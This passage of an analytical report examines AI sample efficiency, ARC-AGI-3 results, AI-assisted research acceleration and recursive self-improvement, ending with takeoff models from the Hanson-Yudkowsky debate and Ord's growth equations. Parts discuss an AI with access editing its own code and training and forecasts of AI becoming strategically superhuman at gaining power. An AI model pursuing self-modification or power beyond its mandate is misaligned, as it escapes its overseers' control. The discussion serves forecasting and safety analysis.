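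Even that comparison has weaknesses. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to save time but none to save actions. Someone who can find out what a button does by pressing it has little reason to spend two minutes deducing the answer. Astra could think for any length of time between actions without losing marks, so part of its lead may come from careful thinking rather than from learning more per action. On the other hand, the human median leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, which overstates how well people did.

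Astra's learning was also expensive. Human participants attempted about nine games per session, so a completed game cost ARC Prize roughly $18. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games. At electricity prices, the energy a person's brain uses in one attempt costs less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's expense doesn't count against it under Chollet's definition, which leaves out computing costs.

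Prior knowledge is harder to dismiss. Nobody had played the hidden games before, but that doesn't necessarily mean everyone started level. Someone who has played ten thousand puzzle games will usually work out a new one faster than someone who has played five, but this doesn't show that she learns faster in general. The designers limited the games to basic ideas such as objects and movement, so knowing law or chemistry gives no advantage, but having practised on similar games could still help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of problem affected the earlier versions once developers' training data began to target them.

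An open model can also learn the games on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that used a downloadable model, compressed to run on a single graphics processor for nine hours. The model tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Nobody adjusted the model's parameters on the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its current session or its files.

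The most important limit is that the games are short. A person plays nine games in 90 minutes, spending about ten minutes on each. The results therefore show that the best models can match or beat people at ten minutes of learning in a small world with fixed rules and a definite goal, but they are not evidence about learning a job over six months. The models' performance fits the view that they are relatively good at short-run learning, though supporters of that view might not have expected them to overtake people so soon.

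### Learning over months

The best-known comparison for long-run learning is with children. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, which is a generous estimate, will have heard about 130 million by age 18. A model trained on ten trillion words has been given about 76,000 times as many.

The factor of 76,000 exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency. The model also learns dozens of languages, organic chemistry and tax law, which is more than any 18-year-old knows. The child can see and touch what people are talking about, and her parents answer her questions. Developers have no reason to limit how much text they use, so that amount doesn't show how much a model needs. A fairer comparison would give a model about as many words as a child gets. BabyLM, a competition held since 2023, does this by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer. Models trained on that much text learn a good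 deal of English grammar but have far less general knowledge than a teenager. People still seem to be far more sample-efficient than models.

Vakde ran a similar experiment with puzzles in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Vakde trained a small network from scratch, without any pretraining on text, on roughly a thousand ARC puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2's. Vakde chose ARC because it offers few examples and because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training ones. The network's 44% isn't far below the human average of 64%, even though the people had a lifetime of experience with shapes. Learning by adjusting parameters doesn't always require an enormous amount of data, at least in a small domain.

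A pretrained model can learn some things from very little data. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model had seen almost no Kalamang in training, but it translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam later found that most of the benefit in tests like this came from the translated sentences and little from the grammar explanations. So the model may have learned more by matching examples than by studying rules, but it still learned from a few hundred sentences what it would have needed far more text to learn in pretraining.

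Without continual learning, though, what the model learned about Kalamang didn't carry over to the next session. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied their definition of AGI to GPT-5 in 2025, they gave it zero for long-term memory storage.

Developers can make an AI system's lessons last either by saving them as text or by training the model further, which changes its parameters. Text is easier, and the ARC-AGI-3 systems used it. An assistant that wrote a page of notes every working day would have 250 pages after a year, which a current model can read in one go. The difficulty is deciding what to write. It is easy to note that the Leeds office always pays late, but hard to write down an experienced mechanic's sense that an engine sounds slightly wrong, and people acquire a lot of their skill in that form.

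Changing the parameters could store that kind of skill, but training on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A developer can reduce the damage by mixing in old material, but this makes the training run longer and more expensive. Somebody also has to turn the new experience into training exercises. If a model works on a sales team for three months, for example, it isn't obvious which of the thousands of emails it handled count as successes.

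Some people think models are poor at long projects simply because they have never practised them. Their training tasks are mostly short, so they rarely have to keep learning about one thing for days. If so, longer exercises should largely fix the problem. Critics reply that a person who had only ever done eight-hour school projects could probably manage a year-long one after a difficult start. Teachers, however, have seen students who have written only short essays flounder when they first attempt a long one. Those students usually improve after two or three attempts, but a model might need thousands, and nobody can give it thousands of year-long projects one after another.

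### New mathematics

In autumn 2026 language models produced correct new ideas in mathematics, whereas in 2025 a critic could still claim that no language model had ever produced one in any field.

One of the results concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. For a list of *n* numbers, the obvious methods take about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could reduce this to *n* to a fixed power below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted this with a method that takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this reduces the number of steps by under 2%, which is too little to matter in practice, but the result is important because many other results in computer science relied on the assumption. An internal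 Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

The same week, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are spread out that had been open since 1859.

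So AI can produce new ideas, including some that specialists had looked for and missed. This doesn't mean it learns efficiently, since AlphaZero also made discoveries while learning very inefficiently. Judging efficiency requires knowing how many attempts failed before one succeeded, which a finished proof doesn't show.

Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a formal proof and discard it if it is wrong. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of working, a system that learns nothing from its failures still has about a 63% chance of solving the problem within a million attempts. A system that studied each failure and changed its approach might succeed on the thirtieth attempt, and its published proof could look exactly the same.

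Blind search can't be the explanation, however. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are 20 plausible choices at each one, there are about 10^65 possible paths, far too many for any computer to search. If good judgement narrows the choice to an average of 1.5 per step, the number falls to about 640 million. So a system that finds such a proof must be very good at telling promising steps from hopeless ones. This judgement is probably partly crystallised, from having read nearly every mathematics paper and practised on millions of problems, and partly fluid, from getting much better at judging this particular problem while working on it.

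GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can learn in ten minutes. Part of the gap is due to the harness used for the games, which discarded the model's reasoning. But the model's knowledge of graph theory also helped with the conjecture and was no use in the games.

According to Faisal, the organisers of ARC Prize think the proofs and the games draw on the same abilities, which are finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. They also think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. Their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. If Moshkovitz is right about the Unique Games proof, AI has already created new ideas in at least one field.

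### Telling learning and knowledge apart

A final score reflects both what a system could do at the start and what it learned along the way. Suppose a person and a model both translate an invented language with 85% accuracy after 100 examples. If the person started at 0% and the model at 80%, because the language resembles others in its training data, the person has learned much more. Testing both of them before the first example, and again after 10 and 50, would show this difference.

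Existing measurements control for different things, and none controls for everything.

| Measurement | What it controls for | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| School and professional exams | Very little | Stored knowledge |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Factual knowledge | Practice on similar puzzles; long search |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Factual knowledge and the number of actions | Practice on similar games; long thought between actions |
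| Training from scratch on a small, fixed set of examples | Everything the system learned earlier | Ideas that the designers built in |
| Proofs of open problems | Copying the answer | Stored techniques; any number of failed attempts |

Cost per task is useful, but it measures neither fluid nor crystallised intelligence. The cost can be high because a system reasons at length about two examples, or very low because it has encountered the puzzle before.

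Long-run learning needs a test that lasts for months, and here AI has an advantage over people as a subject for experiments. An examiner can keep an untouched copy of the system from the first day. After three months in a job, she gives the experienced system and the untouched copy the same new assignments. The difference,

learning = score of the experienced system − score of the untouched copy,

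leaves out everything the system knew before it started. If the untouched copy scores 70 and the experienced one 74, the system has gained four points from three months' work, however impressive 74 looks beside a human colleague. Running the experienced system both with and without its notes would then show how much of the gain is in the notes. The examiner can't keep an untouched copy of the colleague, but she can test her on the first day. If the colleague went from 30 to 75 over the same three months, she learned far more from the job than the system did, even though their final scores are almost the same.

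## Could a slow learner make itself a fast one?

An AI system that learns slowly can improve itself in two ways. It can produce new knowledge and train on it (the *knowledge loop*), and it can look for better methods of thinking and learning (the *algorithm loop*). Both are kinds of recursive self-improvement, because each round builds on the one before.

### The two loops

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how the knowledge loop works.

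1. DeepMind started with existing knowledge, a large collection of games between strong human players.
2. It trained a neural network on those games. The network could then suggest good moves at a glance, which is roughly crystallised intelligence.
3. A search procedure tried out the suggested moves, the likely replies and so on for many moves ahead. It usually found something better than the network's first suggestion.
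4. The program played against itself, and the result of each game showed which side had done better.
5. DeepMind trained the networks on the new games and went back to step 3.

The loop works because search finds much better moves than the network would pick alone. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that used no human games, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. At those ratings, the weaker player should win fewer than one game in 100,000. The network learned from the moves that search found in self-play games, so the next search began with better suggestions.

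The knowledge loop made these programs extremely good at Go, but it didn't change how they learned. AlphaZero, which used the same loop for chess, adjusted its network by the same rule throughout training.

The loop is also harder to run outside games. Go has a clear winner and a limited choice of moves, while a new theory of inflation may take years to test. Developers run the loop for language models mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a computer can check the results.

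Even so, the knowledge loop might achieve a great deal without any improvement in fluid intelligence. Suppose one system reasons no better than today's models but has learned everything civilisation would discover in the next 300 years, while another is far cleverer than any human but knows only what people knew in the year 600. A hospital would find the first much more useful, at least at first.

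In the algorithm loop, the system researches learning methods. It finds a method that learns more from each example, its developers use that method to train a successor, and the successor learns faster and so does better research. One turn of this loop probably takes many turns of the knowledge loop, because anyone looking for a better learning method first has to discover many smaller facts about how networks learn.

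The knowledge loop can also produce a faster learner as a by-product. Models acquire the skill of in-context learning during training, so a system can slowly learn how to learn quickly, given an enormous amount of practice. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) practised for billions of steps on a huge variety of simulated three-dimensional tasks. Afterwards it could work out an unfamiliar task of that kind in a few tries, about as fast as a person, without any change to its parameters. Evolution similarly took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that can learn to drive in ten hours.

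### Advantages over a human researcher

A person who learns slowly can't do much about it, but an AI that learns slowly is in a better position to become faster, mainly because its developers can copy it.

It takes about 25 years to raise and educate one human AI researcher. Once an AI has learned the job, its developers can start another copy in minutes, so the slow education has to happen only once. If the job changes, the copies can divide the new practice between them.

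The copies can also share what they learn. Human researchers often don't publish their failures, so somebody else tries the same idea again. Copies of an AI can keep a common record of every attempt, and their developers can train the next version on it. But new training can damage old skills, and identical copies tend to overlook the same things.

Finally, an AI with the right access can work on its own code and training. It can give a small copy of itself more short-term memory or different training, measure the result and discard the copy if it is worse, whereas a human can't double her short-term memory or repeat her childhood with different teachers. It can also write practice exercises for subjects it is bad at. If it could write these exercises automatically for each new subject, it would still need a lot of practice, but it might get through it quickly enough that users wouldn't mind.

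However, being able to read a model's billions of parameters isn't enough to know which ones to change. The system would still have to do research to work that out, and slow learners may be bad at research.

### Does it take fluid intelligence to invent fluid intelligence?

In 2026, AI forecasters argued about whether a slow learner could make itself a fast one. One gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five and a half years, and a 25% chance within two and a half. The forecaster expected the automated researchers to have much more fluid intelligence than current models, but to rely heavily on knowledge and practice. The forecaster then expected AI to overtake people at everything, including fluid intelligence, three months to four years after research was automated.

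Other estimates also moved earlier. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised its estimate of the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. It did so partly because AI had become much better at very large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

The first forecaster argued that a system could replace the best human researchers without learning as well as they do. Over a project of a few months, it might learn about as well as a somewhat weaker human scientist and make up the difference with its knowledge, its training and the number of copies at work.

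A second forecaster described three ways AI might become overwhelmingly powerful and assigned them rough probabilities. "Strategically superhuman" here means better than humanity at gaining and using power.

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI can become strategically superhuman without much fluid intelligence | 80% |
| Language models will develop fluid intelligence through fairly obvious improvements to current methods | 40% |
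| One or two breakthroughs are missing, and AI engineers will help to find them | 30% |

These probabilities can add up to 150% because more than one of the claims can be true. Only the last two exclude each other, since either breakthroughs are missing or they aren't. Together they come to 70%, which leaves 30% for neither. The 80% is about whether AI needs fluid intelligence to become so powerful. Since 80% and 70% add up to 50 points more than 100%, the forecaster must think it at least 50% likely that AI could do without high fluid intelligence and will get it anyway.

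A sceptic in the same debate thought it strange to give such different possibilities such similar probabilities, unless all the probabilities were based on a single belief. The forecaster partly agreed, and said that a world where one idea is still missing looks very much like a world where only engineering remains.

The sceptic's main objection was that the argument is circular. Language models are good at problems that resemble ones people have solved many times, but nobody has invented a machine with high fluid intelligence, and doing so probably takes new concepts. If it does, the inventing itself requires a lot of fluid intelligence, and AI that lacks it will hardly bring the invention closer. The sceptic put the chance of AGI, meaning a system with strong fluid intelligence, at about 5% within five to ten years.

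On this view, automating today's AI research may not help much, because that research hasn't produced the missing insights. Doing ten times as much of it might only produce more of the wrong results. Compilers and search engines also saved researchers a lot of time, but concluding from them that AGI was a few years away would have been a mistake.

The second forecaster replied that AI research mostly doesn't depend on brilliant insights, because researchers can list twenty obvious things to try, try them all and keep what works. They jokingly call this "grad-student descent", after gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Making models bigger and letting them practise on generated mathematics problems were both obvious ideas, and both worked after a lot of engineering. A large number of AIs working as engineers could do much more of this work than graduate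 students ever did.

The sceptic instead attributed these successes to the training text, which people had written and which already contained the results of human thinking. Extracting abilities from that text proved surprisingly easy, but this is little evidence of how easy it is to build a mind that could have written it. This is a good point about pretraining, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning, where models improve through trial and error on problems that no human has solved for them.

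Another reply doesn't require AI to have the crucial idea. If AI took over the routine work, the most gifted human researchers could spend all their time on the missing piece, with thousands of tireless engineers to test their suggestions. Everyone could see what was missing, and whoever found it would become very rich. The sceptic doubted that people's time can be redirected so easily and expected the important steps to continue at human speed. But the sceptic hadn't previously considered a hundred thousand technical PhDs working on the problem, and said that this would substantially shorten the estimate if it were likely.

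Evolution produced fluid intelligence without having any, so the claim that only fluid intelligence can invent it is false if taken literally. The sceptic needs the weaker premise that a search without much insight would take too long or use too many resources. That could well be true, since evolution needed an enormous number of organisms.

The forecasters' conclusion that AI can become very powerful while still learning slowly depends on knowledge being a good enough substitute for fast learning in most work. Their conclusion that a slow learner can become a fast one depends on the remaining ideas being close enough to existing methods to be found through many low-resource tests, or on people supplying the rest. The circularity objection applies only to the second conclusion. It also leaves much of the first forecaster's case unaffected, because only about a quarter of that case relied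 on automated researchers finding a way to human-level fluid intelligence. The rest relied on trends in research automation and in fluid intelligence itself.

### Has ordinary research made machines learn from less?

Ordinary research has already improved sample efficiency, as we would expect if the remaining ideas are close to existing methods. The clearest record comes from Atari video games.

In 2015 DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while a professional games tester practised each one for about two hours. DQN reached at least three quarters of the tester's score on 29 of the games. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero did about as well as DQN on a standard set of 26 games after only two hours of play on each, roughly a 500th of the experience. Its median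 score across those games was slightly above the human level.

EfficientZero learns more from its two hours because it learns to predict what will happen next in the game, and can try out moves in its predictions instead of in the game itself. The approach comes from MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, and EfficientZero adds three improvements, each based on fairly familiar ideas. This progress looks more like research as the forecasters describe it than as the sceptic does.

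The hardest games took far more practice. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual collection, but it needed up to about 40 years of play per game. Two years later, DeepMind researchers cut this 200-fold, to about 75 days. That is still hundreds of times as long as the tester practised, though the tester had also spent a lifetime looking at objects and guessing the aim of games.

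Language models have a shorter record, because researchers took up the problem mainly once the supply of new text began to run low. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a model could do with a small amount of text and unlimited computing power. They combined existing techniques, using larger models, stronger measures to prevent memorisation, and the averaged predictions of several models. They estimated that this combination would need about a fifth of the text to match their ordinary recipe.

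The slow general learner needs a 2,500-fold improvement to match a person. A fivefold gain is much smaller than that, but gains multiply, so five of them would give a factor of 3,125. It isn't clear that five such improvements exist, or that they would all work together.

Sample efficiency suits trial and error because a computer can grade it. The researcher trains a system on a small, fixed set of examples and then tests it, which gives the algorithm loop a clear result, somewhat like the outcome of a game of Go. Vakde's network, which learned ARC puzzles from scratch, cost 67 cents to train, so a million variations on it would cost $670,000.

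A learning method that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and testing it on the large one can cost millions of dollars. It also takes a long time to measure how quickly an AI learns a job, because each test has to last for months. A slow learner is therefore more likely to become fast at learning puzzles and games than at learning jobs.

People, who have fluid intelligence, made all the improvements described here. The record suggests that the steps are often small, but someone still had to choose which ones to take.

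### When AI does only part of the research

A slow learner might do the coding and run the experiments, while people choose the experiments and make sense of surprising results. *Amdahl's law*, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for computers in 1967, gives the limit on how much this can help. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s].

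Suppose AI speeds up tasks that take up a fraction p of a project's time. Even if it does them instantly, the rest takes as long as before, so the project can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast. For example, if coding and running experiments take 80 days of a 100-day project and AI does them instantly, the other 20 days remain, and the project goes five times as fast.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Greatest possible speedup |
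|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The sceptic used this law to argue that automation might speed up AI research by a factor of 1.5 or 2, but not much more, because people would still do the hard parts. If those parts require fast learning, a slow learner can't remove the limit until it learns faster.

But the law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, and researchers may be able to reorganise it. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's experiments is useful, compared with one in a hundred of a slow AI's. The AI then needs twenty times as many experiments for each useful result. That hardly matters if an experiment costs 67 cents, and the researcher can spend those 20 days on something else, but if an experiment costs a million dollars, the researcher's judgement is worth paying for.

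Computing power also limits the speedup, because even a perfect team of researchers has to wait for its experiments to run.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

The models of late 2026 learned short games about as efficiently as people but were much weaker at learning over months. Their effect on AI research, which was already large by most measures, is therefore some evidence of what slow learners can do.

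In August 2026 a small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used a combined score on many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

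METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%.

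In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if overall progress doubles in speed, researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast. Capability grows because of better methods and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

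Better methods, in turn, come from both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate at which methods improve = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the rate of progress with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

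The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a speedup of 1.8 times for methods and about 3 times for researchers' work, before allowing for harder discoveries. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over at least 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on, unless they have changed how they work.

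OpenAI's figures suggest that AI could do much less than that without help. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The two companies' figures don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher may be able to fix a failed attempt in five minutes and still save most of a day.

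Counts of activity are weaker evidence. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding agents can also be expensive, with some researchers running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

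METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides cleaner evidence of something narrower. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how fast people would have been without either. The task was also one where progress is easy to measure and trial and error works well.

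None of this settles the argument about circularity, because the sceptic also expected a speedup of 1.5 to 2. The continuing trend matters more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If the speedup rises well above 2 while people still supply all the important ideas, either finding those ideas is a very small part of the work or the extra engineering helps people find them.

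In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction. The company aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

The most direct test of the sceptic's premise is whether AI can invent a better learning method by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that technique. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best efforts achieved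 15% of the human technique's improvement.

This result counts against the view that AI engineers can find better learning methods through trial and error, since the agents had a clear score to aim at and could try many ideas. But they were measured against a single, successful technique. Most human researchers with the same budget would also fail to match a published breakthrough, so we don't know how the agents compare with a typical researcher. Giving human teams the same task, and repeating the test with each new generation of models, would be more informative. If the agents' share climbs from 15% towards 100% while they still need far more examples than people to learn a new job, that would show that a slow learner can invent faster ways to learn.

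## What kind of takeoff would slow general systems produce?

Slow general systems could produce a gradual or sudden takeoff, depending on where an AI's power comes from. If it comes mainly from stored knowledge, a slow learner gains power about as fast as it can gather experience. If it comes mainly from the method of learning, a slow learner may stay limited for years and then improve very quickly when somebody finds a better method.

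### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely fast. In 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, they debated a motion about power as well as speed, on whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

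Hanson thought the answer depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. In the scenario he argued against, one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. That AI finds further insights faster than every other team put together, until it thinks well enough to learn anything else very quickly. It might go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world combined within a few weeks. Crystallised intelligence hardly matters in this scenario, because a good enough learner soon acquires it.

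Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is the difference between people and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that one improvement led to another in our ancestors. For example, getting better at predicting each other helped them understand themselves. A few million years of such changes produced a species that can do science, which its relatives cannot.

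Hanson attributes most of the difference to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, so knowledge accumulated over generations, and this could have happened without a major change in the brain's design. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the ability to learn from what others say is itself a better way of learning.

Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying Yudkowsky's scenario with people and computers. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. Yet it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that improving tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community, as well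 as a few big ones. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that can redesign their own brains, which Engelbart's team couldn't do.

The most interesting example Hanson cites for the slow general learner is the work of Douglas Lenat, who built an early self-improving program called Eurisko. Lenat decided that AI learned slowly mainly because it knew so little, so he had people start entering common-sense facts by hand into a database called Cyc. If he was right, a slow learner should speed up as its knowledge grows. Hanson admitted in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions, says Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc were easy to score in his favour. Lenat's general idea has held up better than Cyc, since language models trained on a great deal of text can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

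Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, taught itself for three days and played better than any earlier version. Hanson had expected that kind of knowledge to keep progress gradual. In response to a similar claim about earlier Go programs, he had already accepted that one innovation can sometimes greatly improve a single product, such as a Go program, though he thought such leaps were rare. But he argued that an AGI would need a range of skills more like that of a whole nation, and that nations grow much more steadily than firms.

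Commenting on Yudkowsky's post some years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed something similar, since a simple design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs. The two models support Yudkowsky's view that the method can be simple, but they also support Hanson's view that content matters, because GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. None of these systems learned efficiently. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days because a computer can play Go very fast, so a sudden gain in ability doesn't require good sample efficiency.

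### A toy model

Suppose an AI is 100 units of knowledge short of everything humanity knows and learns 5 units in its first year. It gets the same amount of experience every year, so it can learn faster only if its learning efficiency improves. The table shows how much of the gap it has closed if that efficiency stays constant, grows by 50% a year, or stays constant for ten years and then increases tenfold.

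| End of year | Constant efficiency | Growing 50% a year | Tenfold jump after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 66 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | closed | 50 |
| 11 | 55 | closed | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | closed | closed |

The gap takes 20 years to close if efficiency stays constant and about six if it grows steadily. With the jump in efficiency, it takes 11 years, and half of the gap closes in the last year.

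For the first ten years, nobody could tell the constant path from the one with the jump by looking at what the AI had learned. Anyone extending the trend in year ten would expect to wait another decade, and would be nine years off if the jump came. Steady growth gives more warning, because the yearly gains are visibly larger by year three.

The date of the jump matters more than its size. Compared with a tenfold jump after year ten, a hundredfold jump at the same point would close the gap only about 11 months sooner, while a tenfold jump after year five would close it four and a half years sooner.

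Closing the gap only brings the AI level with humanity, while takeoff concerns its progress beyond that point. If new knowledge were as easy to discover as old knowledge is to learn, the next 100 units would take 20 years at constant efficiency, about a year and a half with steady growth, and two years at the efficiency reached after the jump. Discovery is probably much harder than learning, but if it were equally hard in all three cases, they would still rank in the same order by speed.

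### What the model leaves out

In the model, every unit is equally hard. If each unit instead took 2% more experience than the one before, the constant learner would need about 62 years, the one that jumps would need 15, and the steadily improving one eight and a half. Growing difficulty slows a learner much less if its efficiency is also growing. The units may also differ in value, since the last few might be the ones an AI needs to do research. Developers can often give a system more experience each year by running more copies.

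The largest omission is the cause of the improvement. The model simply assumes that efficiency grows or jumps, whereas in recursive self-improvement the AI's own work produces the gains. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common way to represent this:

rate at which capability grows = *k* × *A*^*r*.

Here *A* is the AI's present capability, *k* is a constant and *r* describes how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long as the last, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is 2, each takes half as long. If the first doubling then took a year, the second would take six months and the third three months, and capability would become infinite by the end of the second year. Ord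 doubts that anyone literally expects this, and takes the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take effect first.

In one version of the model, *A* is how efficiently AI researchers use computing power, so that doubling it lets twice as many of them run on the same chips. Then

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*,

where *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated work, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer. It is therefore a good description of what slow learners might do before they find a way to learn faster. Their copies might all try the same things, however, which would make *λ* small.

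Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that self-improvement should either peter out or accelerate explosively, since only an exact balance would keep progress at a pace people could follow. A commenter objected that growth can happen at any rate and that no line separates fast from slow. Ord's equation supports the objection. If *r* is 1.05, progress accelerates, but a system whose first doubling takes five years will have improved a thousandfold before its doubling time falls to three and a half years.

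Ord adds the *generation time*, which is how long one AI takes to produce the next. Capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero. A minimum generation time of six months would rule this out, even with very large improvements in each generation, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

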